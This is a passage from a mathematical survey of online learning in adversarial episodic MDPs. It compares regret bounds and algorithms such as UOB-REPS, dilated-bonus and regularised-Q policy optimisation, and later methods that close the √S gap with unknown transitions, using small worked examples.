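$$\hat q_k(s,a)\Big(1-\frac{q_k(s,a)}{u_k(s,a)}\Big)\le u_k(s,a)-q_k(s,a).$$

This is the difference between the visit probabilities of one policy under two plausible laws, the same kind of quantity as the occupancy error. The proof bounds both by total variation distance, and each bound is a factor of $\sqrt S$ worse than the best possible rate, $H\sqrt{SAK}$. If all layers are the same size, $\sqrt{S/H}$ of the loss comes from assuming the worst alignment between the errors and the value function. The remaining $\sqrt H$ comes from letting the future cost vary by as much as $H$ at every step. The average variances contributed by the individual moves sum to the variance of an episode's total cost, which is at most $H^2$, so the moves cannot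 all contribute $H^2$.

### A lower bound that holds with full information

Rosenberg and Mansour compared their result with a lower bound of $\sqrt{HSAK}$. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) had already proved a larger one, $H\sqrt{SAK}$, for processes whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step, and *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) later revisited that bound. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, as when a repair is equally likely to succeed on every day of the week, the learner can pool its observations from all steps, and the lower bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

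A simple example gives the larger bound. An episode has 10 steps, and there are 5 actions. In the first three steps, the learner can move through a tree to any of 50 decision states. Each action in a decision state leads to a good chain, where the remaining six steps cost nothing, or to a bad chain, where each costs 1. The chance of the good chain is 1/2 for every pair of decision state and action except one, for which it is slightly higher. The process has 93 states.

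The learner must find the best of 250 pairs and can try only one per episode. In a million episodes it can try each pair 4,000 times, which gives the observed success rates a standard error of about 0.008. If the best pair's advantage is also 0.008, the learner cannot reliably pick it out. Each episode in which it chooses another pair costs 0.048 more on average, which adds up to as much as about 48,000 over the whole run. In general, the number of pairs is proportional to SA and a choice affects a cost of order H, so the regret is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$.

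The costs in this example never change, and the learner may know them from the start. Zhang notes that the hard cases used to prove the published bound also share one cost function and differ only in their transitions. Full information therefore does not help, because seeing every cost does not reveal where an action leads. A learner that also knew the transitions could work out the best policy before the first episode and have no regret.

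The table compares the rates for 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a million episodes. The percentages are shares of the largest possible total cost, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Known transitions (O-REPS) | $H\sqrt K$, 0.1% | $\sqrt{HSAK}$, 0.7% |
| Unknown transitions, lower bound | $H\sqrt{SAK}$, 2.2% | $H\sqrt{SAK}$, 2.2% |
| Unknown transitions, UC-O-REPS and UOB-REPS | $HS\sqrt{AK}$, 22% | $HS\sqrt{AK}$, 22% |

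Not knowing the transitions thus raises the best possible regret by at least a factor of about $\sqrt{SA}$ with full information, but only $\sqrt H$ with bandit feedback, where the learner already had to try actions to see their costs. With bandit feedback, the extra factor of $\sqrt S$ in the last row remained until 2026, when new algorithms, including those of Li and Tsuchiya and Zhang, removed it.

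## Can updating each state separately work when the learner must explore?

UOB-REPS handles bandit feedback and unknown transitions, but it has to solve a convex optimisation problem over all plausible occupancy measures. Policy optimisation avoids this by extending MDP-E to episodes. The learner runs exponential weights in each state on estimated Q-values, with no projection onto a polytope. With bandit feedback, however, these estimates are very noisy in states the learner rarely visits.

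### The update and its practical relatives

With known transitions and full information, the learner computes the Q-function $Q_k$ of its policy $\pi_k$ under $c_k$ by working backwards through the layers. It then updates the policy in every state:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{-\eta Q_k(s,a)}.$$

The learner keeps one policy for a whole episode and then restarts, so the proof does not need the slow-change argument of MDP-E. By the performance-difference lemma, the regret is the sum of the local regrets in all the states, each weighted by $q^*(s)$, the probability that the best fixed policy visits state $s$. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) bounds this sum by $H\ln A/\eta+\eta H^3K/2$, and the best $\eta$ gives $H^2\sqrt{2K\ln A}$.

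As $\eta$ grows, the update approaches policy iteration, a standard planning method that switches to the action with the lowest Q-value in every state. If the costs never changed, policy iteration would find the best policy within H episodes. Against an opponent, it would switch actions fully in response to each episode's costs, just before those costs changed.

Several widely used methods for training neural-network policies make nearly the same update. Cai and colleagues show that it matches one step of natural policy gradient, trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). These methods all limit how far the new policy moves from the old one. In terms of costs, PPO's version of the problem is to minimise

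$$\sum_s q_k(s)\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)Q_k(s,a)+\frac1\eta D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $q_k(s)$ is the probability that the current policy visits $s$, and $D$ is the relative entropy. The factor $q_k(s)$ multiplies the whole bracket, so it does not affect the best choice in state $s$, which is the exponential-weights update.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) makes the same point about natural policy gradient. An ordinary gradient step in state $s$ is proportional to $q_k(s)$, so the policy changes slowly in states the learner rarely visits. The natural gradient rescales the step to cancel this factor. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same formula for undiscounted total-reward problems.

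The cancellation assumes that the learner knows the Q-values in every state. Practical methods such as TRPO update the policy only in the states they have just visited, while the algorithms in this section update it in every state.

### Noise in a rarely visited state

With bandit feedback, the learner has to estimate the Q-values. Let $L_{k,h}$ be the total cost it observes in episode $k$ from step $h$ to the end. If the transitions are known, a natural estimate for a pair in layer $h$ is

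$$\hat Q_k(s,a)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{L_{k,h}}{q_k(s,a)}&\text{if the learner visited }(s,a),\\[2mm]0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

which is right on average. The regret bound for exponential weights contains the squares of these estimates. In state $s$ they contribute up to $\eta H^2A/q_k(s)$ per episode, and the performance-difference lemma multiplies this by $q^*(s)$. The total is

$$\eta H^2A\sum_{k}\sum_s\frac{q^*(s)}{q_k(s)}.$$

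Because the weights come from $q^*$, a single state that the learner rarely visits can make the total very large. If the weights were the learner's own visit probabilities, every ratio would be 1 and the total would be $\eta H^2SAK$.

For example, suppose an episode has two steps. In the starting state, going left leads to state L and going right leads to state R, both at no cost. Each action in L costs 0.5. In R, action $x$ costs 0.4 and action $y$ costs 0.6. The best policy is to go right and then choose $x$.

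Suppose the learner goes right in only 1% of episodes and chooses between $x$ and $y$ with equal probability. Going right and going left then both have a Q-value of 0.5, so updating with the true Q-values would not make the learner go right more often. When it does reach R, it divides the observed cost by 0.005, which gives an estimated cost of 80 if it took $x$ or 120 if it took $y$, and it records 0 for the other action. With $\eta=0.01$, taking $x$ once reduces its probability from 0.5 to 0.31, although $x$ is the better action.

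On average, the weighted sum of squared estimates, $\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid s)\hat Q_k(s,a)^2$, is 52 per episode in R and about 0.5 in L. Weighting the two states by the learner's visit probabilities would give about 1. But the regret bound uses the best policy's visit probabilities, and that policy always goes to R, so the bound contains the full 52.

Many earlier analyses avoided this problem by assuming that the ratio $q^*(s)/q_k(s)$ is bounded. The condition $\beta>0$ for MDP-Exp3 has the same effect, because every policy then visits every state often enough. Without such an assumption, the learner must explore.

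### Optimism, first for the transitions and then for the costs

Cai and colleagues combined policy optimisation with exploration in the setting where transitions are unknown and the learner has full information. Their algorithm, OPPO, estimates the expected future cost from past paths and subtracts a bonus that shrinks as the learner visits a state-action pair more often. The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, the estimate of $Q_k(s,a)$ never exceeds the cost of $(s,a)$ plus the expected value, under the true transitions, of the estimated future cost.

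This removes the errors in states that only the best policy visits, because errors in that direction do not add to the regret. The remaining error is at most twice the bonus in each state the learner visits, and the bonus shrinks in those states. If every state has its own transition probabilities, the regret is of order $S^2A\sqrt K$ up to logarithmic factors. This is larger than the UC-O-REPS bound by a factor of $S\sqrt A/H$, which is about 22 for 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps.

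With full information, the estimated Q-values stay between 0 and $H$, so no state can contribute much noise. *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback* (Efroni, Shani and colleagues, 2020) handles the harder case where the estimates have no such limit. Its algorithm divides each observed cost by the upper occupancy bound plus a small constant $\gamma$, and evaluates the policy under the most favourable plausible transition law, so an estimated Q-value is at most $H/\gamma$.

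The analysis bounds the sum of squared estimates in any state by $H/\gamma$ times the estimated value of that state. The estimated values may be large in a few episodes, but with high probability they add up to at most about $HK$, even in a state the learner almost never visits. The noise is therefore of order $\eta K/\gamma$, ignoring other factors. The trade-off is the same as in the 2010 analysis of MDP-Exp3, so the best rate is again $K^{2/3}$.

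The full bound is of order $HS\sqrt A\,K^{2/3}$, apart from a lower-order term. This was the first sublinear regret bound for policy optimisation with bandit feedback and unknown transitions. The same paper proves a rate of $\sqrt K$ when the costs come from fixed distributions. Efroni and colleagues left open whether the slower rate against an opponent was a real weakness of policy optimisation.

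### Dilated bonuses

Luo, Wei and Lee (2021), in *Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs*, showed that updating each state separately can work when the learner must explore. Their algorithm gives the learner a bonus for going to states where its estimates are noisy.

Let $b_k(s)$ be a bound on the noise in state $s$. With known transitions, $b_k(s)$ is at most $6\eta H^2A/q_k(s)$. Suppose the learner uses $c_k-b_k as its cost function, and assume for now that this does not change the noise. Its regret on these reduced costs is then at most a small term plus $\sum_k\langle q^*,b_k\rangle$. The reduction also lowers the best policy's total cost by the same amount, so the two sums cancel when we return to the original costs. The regret on the original costs is therefore at most the small term plus $\sum_k\langle q_k,b_k\rangle$. This last sum is at most $6\eta H^2SAK$ because $q_k(s)$ cancels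 the denominator in the bound on $b_k(s)$.

The flaw in this argument is that the bonuses also go into the exponential weights, where they add noise of their own. If the learner increased the bonus to cover that extra noise, the larger bonus would add yet more noise. Luo and colleagues solved this by increasing the future bonuses by a small factor at each layer:

$$B_k(s,a)=b_k(s)+\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar B_k(s'),\qquad \bar B_k(s)=\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid s)B_k(s,a),$$

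with $\bar B_k$ equal to zero after the last layer. They call $B_k$ a "dilated" bonus. The learner runs exponential weights on $\hat Q_k-B_k$.

If $\eta$ is small enough, the extra noise in state $s$ is at most $\bar B_k(s)/H$. After moving all the bonuses to the right-hand side, the regret is at most a term of order $H/\eta$, up to logarithms, plus the sum over all episodes of

$$\sum_s q^*(s)\Big[b_k(s)+\frac1H\bar B_k(s)+\bar B_k(s)-\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)B_k(s,a)\Big],$$

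where $\pi^*$ is the best fixed policy. Let $W_h$ be the sum of $q^*(s)\bar B_k(s)$ over the states in layer $h$. In the last term, the recursion replaces $B_k(s,a)$ with $b_k(s)$ plus the dilated future bonus. The two copies of $b_k(s)$ cancel, and following $\pi^*$ from layer $h$ leads to the states of layer $h+1$ with probabilities $q^*$. Layer $h$ therefore contributes exactly

$$\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)(W_h-W_{h+1}).$$

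Summing over the layers cancels every term except $(1+1/H)W_1$. The first layer contains only the starting state, which every policy visits with probability 1, so the best policy's visit probabilities disappear from the bound. Without the factor $1+1/H$ in the recursion, each layer would leave a remainder of $W_h/H$, which still depends on those probabilities.

The factor multiplies the bonuses in the last layer by $(1+1/H)^{H-1}$. With the factor in front of $W_1$, the total multiplier is at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is below $e$, so the regret from noise is at most three times $\sum_k\langle q_k,b_k\rangle$. With known transitions, the best $\eta$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, up to logarithms.

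In the two-step example with $\eta=0.000025$, the bonus is about 0.12 in R and 0.0012 in L. Dilation multiplies both by 1.5, so the cost appears to be about 0.32 for going right and 0.50 for going left. The learner starts to go right more often and can find out that $x$ has a lower cost than $y$. By the time it goes right in a tenth of episodes, the bonus in R has fallen to about 0.012.

With unknown transitions, the bonus must also cover the uncertainty in the visit probabilities, so the learner computes a lower bound on each probability as well as an upper one. The differences between the two bounds add up to order $HS\sqrt{AK}$ over the run. An error in a visit probability affects an estimate of up to $H$ future costs, which multiplies this sum by $H$. The final regret bound is of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}+H^4$. With 10 steps per episode, it improves on the $K^{2/3}$ bound only after about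 a million episodes, because it grows faster with $H$.

Schlisselberg and colleagues later avoided dilation by bounding the noise by the variance of the Q-values across actions instead of by their squares. The current state's bonus is the same for every action, so it does not affect the variance, and the learner can set the bonus exactly equal to the noise. With known transitions and bandit feedback, the regret is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt H$ than with dilated bonuses.

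### Regularised Q-functions

The bounds of Luo and colleagues were still larger than those of O-REPS and UOB-REPS by a factor of H. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, June 2026) removed this factor for full information. In October, Li and Tsuchiya removed it for bandit feedback with unknown transitions.

They trace the extra factor to counting the same costs many times. A cost in the last step of a ten-step episode is part of the estimated Q-value at all ten states on the path, and the earlier proofs bound the noise in each state's estimate separately.

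Their algorithm estimates individual costs, as UOB-REPS does, and then passes backwards through the layers. With known transitions, it computes

$$\tilde Q_k(s,a)=\hat c_k(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\tilde V_k(s'),\qquad \tilde V_k(s)=-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_a\pi_k(a\mid s)e^{-\eta\tilde Q_k(s,a)}.$$

$\tilde Q_k$ is a "regularised" Q-function. It differs from the ordinary one only in that $\tilde V_k(s)$ is a soft minimum of the Q-values, which lies between their average and their smallest value. The policy update applies exponential weights to $\tilde Q_k$.

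The soft minimum acts as an exploration bonus. Take state R again with $\eta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0$. If the learner reaches R and takes $x$, the estimated costs of $x$ and $y$ are 80 and 0, so their average is 40 and their soft minimum is about 32. If it takes $y$, the average is 60 and the soft minimum is 43. Since the learner reaches R in 1% of episodes, using the soft minimum instead of the average lowers the estimated cost of R by about 0.12 per episode on average, and that of L by only about 0.001. Li and Tsuchiya prove that the update is the same as subtracting an explicit bonus, which in each state equals the average minus the soft minimum.

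Their regret analysis looks at the whole episode at once. Let $V_k(s_1)$ be the ordinary expected total of the estimated costs under $\pi_k$. The regret on the estimated costs in episode $k$ is

$$\langle q_k-q^*,\hat c_k\rangle=\big[\tilde V_k(s_1)-\langle q^*,\hat c_k\rangle\big]+\big[V_k(s_1)-\tilde V_k(s_1)\big].$$

By the definition of $\tilde Q_k$ and the policy update, the first bracket equals

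$$\frac1\eta\sum_s q^*(s)\sum_a\pi^*(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}.$$

Summing over episodes cancels the terms for all the intermediate policies and leaves at most $H\ln A/\eta$. The best policy's visit probabilities multiply only a term of size $\ln A$ in this sum, so a rarely visited state does not make the bound larger.

All the noise is in the second bracket, which is the gap between two values at the starting state. Let $Z$ be the total estimated cost along a new imaginary path drawn from $\pi_k$. The average of $Z$ is $V_k(s_1)$. Jensen's inequality shows that $\tilde V_k(s_1)$ is at least $-\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb E[e^{-\eta Z}]$, so the gap is at most $\frac\eta2\mathbb E[Z^2]$. The value of $\mathbb E[Z^2]$ depends on the learner's own visit probabilities.

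Expanding the square gives two kinds of term:

- The squares of single estimates add up to at most $SA$ on average, as in the analysis of O-REPS.
- Products of estimates from different layers add up to at most $2HS$. The estimate for an earlier pair times its visit probability is at most 1, and the learner visits only one pair per layer.

The noise per episode is therefore at most $\frac\eta2S(A+2H)$, compared with $\eta H^2SA$ when each state is bounded separately. For 10 steps and 5 actions, $A+2H$ is 25 and $H^2A$ is 500. With known transitions, the regret is of order $\sqrt{HS(H+A)K}$, which matches O-REPS up to logarithms if there are at least as many actions as steps.

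If the transitions are unknown, the learner divides by upper bounds on the visit probabilities and uses the most favourable plausible transition probabilities in each backward step. An error in a visit probability now affects the estimate of one cost instead of $H$ costs, so these errors add only order $HS\sqrt{AK}$ to the regret. The total regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AK} + S^3A$, up to logarithms. With 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the second term is larger for the first five million episodes. The full bound for UOB-REPS also contains a term of order $S^3A$.

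The table compares the bounds for policy optimisation with unknown transitions in this example after 100 million episodes. Each percentage is the bound as a share of the largest possible total cost, ignoring constants, logarithms and lower-order terms.

| Method | Feedback | Regret | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive bonus (OPPO) | Full information | $S^2A\sqrt K$ | 50% |
| Optimistic policy optimisation | Bandit | $HS\sqrt A\,K^{2/3}$ | 48% |
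| Dilated bonuses | Bandit | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | 22% |
| Regularised Q-functions | Bandit | $HS\sqrt{AK}$ | 2.2% |

### Computation

Policy optimisation matches the regret of UOB-REPS with much simpler updates. In the example with 100 states, UOB-REPS must optimise jointly over about 4,500 triples of state, action and next state. Efroni and colleagues point out that this problem has no closed-form solution, whereas policy optimisation updates each state with a formula.

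The learner must still calculate occupancy bounds. Dilated bonuses require an upper and a lower bound for every state, which takes about 200 backward passes per episode in this example. The method of Li and Tsuchiya requires an upper bound only for the 10 pairs the learner visited, and one more pass for the regularised Q-function.

Efroni and colleagues see a further advantage in large problems, where a neural network or other non-linear function must replace the table of states. It is unclear how to solve the constrained problem when such a function represents the occupancy measure, but a network can represent a policy directly, and practical methods already train such networks with updates of this kind.

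## What is the lowest regret possible with unknown transitions, and how was it reached?

If the learner does not know the transition law, the lowest regret it can guarantee is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound dates from 2018, but the regret bound for UOB-REPS was larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$. Closing this gap had been an open problem since 2020. Algorithms for full information were the first to remove the $\sqrt S$, but their bounds had extra factors of $H$. In November 2026 new algorithms removed it for bandit feedback as well, and two of them matched the lower bound.

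The rate is the same with full information and with bandit feedback. The lower bound holds even with full information, and a learner with full information can always run a bandit algorithm and ignore the costs of the state-action pairs it did not visit.

### Full information: a value function fixed in advance

UC-O-REPS has the extra $\sqrt S$ because its proof assumes the worst alignment between the errors in the estimated transition probabilities and the value function. *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz, 2024) avoids this assumption. Its algorithm, APO-MVP, runs an expert algorithm in every state, plans with the estimated transition law, and subtracts a bonus of order $H/\sqrt N$ from the cost of a state-action pair visited $N$ times. A bonus that allowed for the worst alignment would be $\sqrt{S_{h+1}}$ times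 larger, where $S_{h+1}$ is the number of states in the next layer.

The smaller bonus is enough because the opponent is oblivious. The bonus has to cover the error in the expected future cost of the best fixed policy. An oblivious opponent fixes all the cost functions before play, so the best policy and its value function do not depend on the learner's data. The errors therefore cannot be systematically correlated with the value function, and most of them cancel. If the opponent reacted to the learner's path, the value function could depend on the data, and the proof would need the larger bonus again. UC-O-REPS can handle such an opponent.

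The learner's own value function depends on the data, so it needs a different argument. The algorithm works backwards through the layers, so its estimated values for the next layer depend only on the transitions out of that layer and later ones, and on when the learner updated its estimates. For any fixed record of update times, the estimated values are independent of the next states observed in the current layer, and most of the errors cancel again. They add up to order $V\sqrt K$ per layer over the whole run, where $V$ is the range of the estimated values. The learner updates only when the visit count of some state-action pair reaches a power of two, which limits the number of possible records. Covering all of them at once multiplies the total by about $\sqrt{SA}$, ignoring logarithms, which gives $\sqrt{SAK}$ instead of $S\sqrt{AK}$.

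These updates are also the main source of the high power of H in the final bound. Each update begins a new epoch and restarts the expert algorithms. Costs with bonuses can reach $H+1$, so the expert algorithms add regret of order $H^3\sqrt E$ in an epoch of E episodes. There are at most $SA\log_2(2K)$ epochs, or about 10,500 for 100 states, 5 actions and a million episodes. The total regret over all epochs is largest when they have the same length, and it is then of order $H^3\sqrt{SAK}$.

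Later papers report this bound with different powers of H. The theorem gives $\sqrt{H^7SAK}$, where S is the number of states per step. If S instead counts the states in all layers, it is H times larger and the bound becomes $H^3\sqrt{SAK}$. Schlisselberg and colleagues, Li and Tsuchiya and Zhang all quote $H^3$, while *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists $H^{7/2}$, the power before this conversion.

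### A smaller power of H

Schlisselberg and colleagues reduced the regret to order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}$, also for full information. They generalised the epoch scheme by running an algorithm for known transitions on the estimated transitions and restarting it whenever a visit count reaches a power of two. If the algorithm has regret $c\sqrt K$ with known transitions, the restarts raise this to about $c\sqrt{SAK}$. Their algorithm, VOPO, has $c=H^{3/2}$.

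O-REPS has $c=H$, which would match the lower bound, but the recipe does not apply to it. The argument about update records works only if the policy in each layer depends only on information from later layers, but the projection in O-REPS adjusts all layers together.

The recipe also uses a different bonus. In APO-MVP the bonuses alone add regret of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}$, so even a perfect algorithm for known transitions would not have reached the lower bound. Schlisselberg and colleagues subtract $\beta/N$ instead, for a fixed number $\beta$. If the future cost after a pair has variance $v$, its estimated average is typically off by $\sqrt{v/N}$, and

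$$\sqrt{\frac vN}=\sqrt{\frac v\beta\cdot\frac\beta N}\le\frac{v}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta}{2N}.$$

The bonus covers the second part but not the first. The variances along an episode add up to at most $H^2$ on average, so the uncovered parts total at most order $H^2K/\beta$. The bonuses add up to about $SA\beta$, because the sum of $1/N$ over the visits to a pair grows only as $\log K$. Setting $\beta=H\sqrt{K/(SA)}$ balances the two totals and gives $H\sqrt{SAK}$. The remaining factor of $\sqrt H$ in the regret comes from VOPO.

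### Bandit feedback: evaluating a policy on later episodes

With bandit feedback, the learner must also estimate $1/q_k(s,a)$, the inverse of the probability that its policy $\pi_k$ visits the state-action pair $(s,a)$. UOB-REPS calculates a bound on this probability from past episodes. Those episodes used other policies, which may rarely have visited the states that $\pi_k$ visits. They also helped to determine $\pi_k$, so they are not independent evidence about it. The learner could keep $\pi_k$ for many more episodes and count its visits, but this would slow its learning.

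Kulkarni and colleagues evaluate $\pi_k$ on later episodes. They build on geometric resampling, which Neu and Bartók introduced in *Importance weighting without importance weights* (2015). This method estimates the inverse of a probability by counting tries up to the first success. Dai and colleagues did this with simulated episodes, which need the transition law. Real episodes follow the true law, but later ones follow later policies instead of $\pi_k$.

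Rejection sampling corrects for the change of policy. Suppose the later episode $j$ follows the path $s_1,a_1,\dots,s_h,a_h$ up to the layer of interest. The learner accepts it with probability

$$\frac12\prod_{i=1}^{h}\frac{\pi_k(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_j(a_i\mid s_i)}.$$

The probability of a path is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and the learner does not need to know them. The chance that an episode follows a given path and the learner accepts it is then exactly half the chance of that path under $\pi_k$. This requires the product of ratios to be at most 2, since the acceptance probability cannot exceed 1.

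In the two-day workshop, a repair succeeds with probability 0.4. In episode $k$ the owner repaired the worn machine with probability 0.5 and ran a good machine with probability 0.8, so the probability of reaching a good machine and running it was 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. In later episodes the owner repairs the worn machine with probability 0.6, which raises that probability to 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.192. The owner accepts such an episode with probability 0.5 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.417. Both happen with probability 0.08, so the owner waits 12.5 episodes on average. Half of that is 6.25, or 1/0.16.

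The policy must change slowly during the wait, or the ratios would become too large. The learner therefore uses the estimate in pieces. After each try, whether or not it succeeds, the learner adds half of the observed cost to the input of exponential weights, and these pieces add up to the full estimate by the end. A pair with visit probability $q$ starts an estimate in a fraction $q$ of episodes, and each estimate lasts about $2/q$ episodes, so only about two are running per pair at any time. The delay adds regret because the learner applies each piece to a policy that has already changed, but this regret is only a factor of H larger than the regret from noise in the estimates.

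Very rare pairs need longer than the policies stay close, which is about $1/(\eta H^3)$ episodes at learning rate $\eta$. The learner estimates the cost of pairs with visit probability below $\eta H^3$ as zero and gives their states a large bonus. The bonuses in all rare pairs add at most about $SA\cdot\eta H^3\cdot H$ per episode to the regret. Together with the regret of order $H/\eta$ from learning slowly, this gives

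$$\frac H\eta+\eta H^4SAK,$$

which is smallest, at order $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK}$, when $\eta=1/(H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK})$. For 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a million episodes, this leaves out pairs that the policy visits less than about once in 700 episodes. The learner still uses a confidence set to identify rare pairs and to compute bonuses, but the width of the set affects only a term of order $H^4S^2A$, which does not grow with K.

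In *Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization*, Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) reduced the regret to order $H^{7/4}\sqrt{SAK}$ without estimating the transitions. Their algorithm, SN-PO, keeps each state's action probabilities fixed for a block of episodes, then divides the total cost that followed the state's actions by the number of visits to that state. The block length is inversely proportional to how often the learner visits the state, so a state visited in 1% of episodes has blocks ten times as long as one visited in 10%. SN-PO stores order $SA$ values and takes order $HA$ time per episode on average.

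### Adding the transition error to the costs

Li and Tsuchiya reached a regret of $H\sqrt{SAK}$ by returning to occupancy measures. In UOB-REPS, two parts of the regret contain the extra $\sqrt S$: the occupancy error, which is the gap between the real and planned cost of the same policy, and the bias from dividing by an upper bound on the visit probability. Li and Tsuchiya deal with each part separately.

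The learner can estimate the occupancy error from its own path. Let $\hat P$ be the planned transition law and $\hat V$ the value function under it. If the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s^+$, the temporal-difference error is

$$\hat V(s^+)-\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s'),$$

the value of the state it reached minus the value the plan predicted on average. By the simulation lemma, these errors along the path add up to the occupancy error on average.

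Earlier proofs bounded this quantity by the width of the confidence set. Li and Tsuchiya instead include it in the costs that the learner minimises. For each visited pair, they add an extra cost to every triple,

$$g(s,a,s')=\frac{\hat V(s^+)-\hat V(s')}{\hat q(s,a)},$$

where $\hat q(s,a)$ is the planned visit probability. For the current plan, the extra costs add up to the temporal-difference errors. For any plan that uses the true law, they average zero.

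In the two-day workshop, suppose the owner repairs the worn machine on day 1 and runs it on day 2. Running it on day 2 costs 0.5 if it is worn and 0 if it is good. The true chance of a successful repair is 0.4, but the plan assumes 0.5, so the planned cost is 1.25 and the real cost is 1.3. A plan that assumes success with probability $p$ has a planned cost of $1.5-0.5p$ and an extra cost of $0.5p-0.2$ on average. These add up to 1.3 for every $p$, so the learner cannot lower its total by assuming that repairs work better than they do.

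Because the costs already include the transition error, the confidence set no longer has to keep shrinking. Once the learner has observed a transition a fixed number of times, it estimates the transition's probability and never changes that estimate. It uses each path only up to the first transition it has not yet observed that many times.

The extra costs can be very large for rarely visited pairs, since they contain a division by $\hat q(s,a)$. The regulariser is therefore a negative entropy plus a logarithmic barrier, a term proportional to $-\log q(s,a)$ that grows without limit as $q(s,a)$ approaches zero. It keeps the relative change of every visit probability small from one episode to the next. The noise is then of order $HSA$ per episode, compared with $SA$ for O-REPS, so the regret is of order

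$$\frac H\eta+\eta HSAK,$$

and the best $\eta$ gives $H\sqrt{SAK}$.

### Delivering each cost gradually

Li and Tsuchiya refine geometric resampling to remove the second $\sqrt S$. They give each observed cost a weight that starts at 1. After each later episode, the learner multiplies the cost by its weight, divides by a fixed number $c$ of logarithmic size, and adds the result to the total it minimises. It then multiplies the weight by $1-\tilde q/c$, where $\tilde q$ is an estimate of the original visit probability from that one episode. If the episode did not visit the pair, $\tilde q$ is zero. Otherwise, it is the product of action-probability ratios from before, without the factor 1/2. The average of $\tilde q$ is exactly $q_k(s,a)$.

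Suppose $c$ is 10, the observed cost is 0.8 and the visit probability was 0.2. The learner adds 0.08 after the next episode, and on average 2% less after each one that follows. Over a long run these additions sum to 0.08/0.02 = 4, which equals the ordinary importance-weighted estimate, 0.8/0.2. The learner never divides by an upper bound, so the bias that contained the second $\sqrt S$ disappears.

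This version does not need the rules of Kulkarni and colleagues for when an estimate starts and stops and how many can run at once. The ratios could become too large if the policy has moved far from the one in use when the cost was observed, so in that case the learner instead reduces the weight by a calculated upper bound on the visit probability. The barrier keeps such cases rare enough that they add only order $H\sqrt{SAK}$ to the regret, up to logarithms. The final guarantee holds with high probability.

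### Turning each error into a product of two errors

Zhang reached the same rate in expectation with B²OMD. This algorithm keeps the confidence set and the upper occupancy bounds $u_k$ of UOB-REPS, but changes the estimates so that each of the two problematic errors becomes a product of two small errors.

To handle the occupancy error, the algorithm adds a bias to the costs. Let $\varphi$ be any function on the states that is zero at the end of the episode. Suppose the bias for each state-action pair is the average of $\varphi$ at the next state under the true transition law, minus $\varphi$ at the current state. For every policy, these biases add up to $-\varphi(s_1)$ on average over a real episode, so they shift every policy's expected cost by the same amount and leave the regret unchanged.

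Under a wrong law the changes do not cancel, and this reduces the occupancy error. If $V$ is the true value function of the current policy and $\tilde V$ an estimate of it, choosing $\varphi=\tilde V$ turns the occupancy error into

$$\sum_{s,a}\hat q(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big(V(s')-\tilde V(s')\big).$$

In the workshop example, the planned probability of a worn machine on day 2 is 0.1 too low, and a worn machine costs 0.5 that day, so the occupancy error is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the learner has estimated the cost of a worn machine as 0.45, the error falls to 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.45) = 0.005.

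Because the learner does not know the true average of $\tilde V$ at the next state, it starts from a low prediction, based on the lower ends of the confidence intervals, and corrects it with the differences between the predicted and observed values. Dividing these differences by $u_k$ causes an error that is again a product of two errors.

For the cost estimates, Zhang multiplies the estimate of UOB-REPS by a correction factor. Let $\tilde q_k(s)$ be the share of recent episodes in which the learner visited state $s$. Leaving out a small constant, the factor is $1+(u_k(s)-\tilde q_k(s))/u_k(s)$, and the estimate then averages

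$$c(s,a)\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac{q_k(s)}{u_k(s)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

In the earlier example with a true visit probability of 0.2, an upper bound of 0.25 and a cost of 0.8, the UOB-REPS estimate averaged 0.64. The corrected estimate averages 0.768, so the bias falls from 20% to 4%.

Both corrections require several episodes with the same policy, so the learner keeps its policy for a block of $2m$ episodes, where $m$ is $S/H$ rounded up. With 100 states and 10 steps, a block has 20 episodes. The learner tosses a coin to decide which half of the block provides the costs and which provides the visits and next states. This makes the two sets of estimates independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages.

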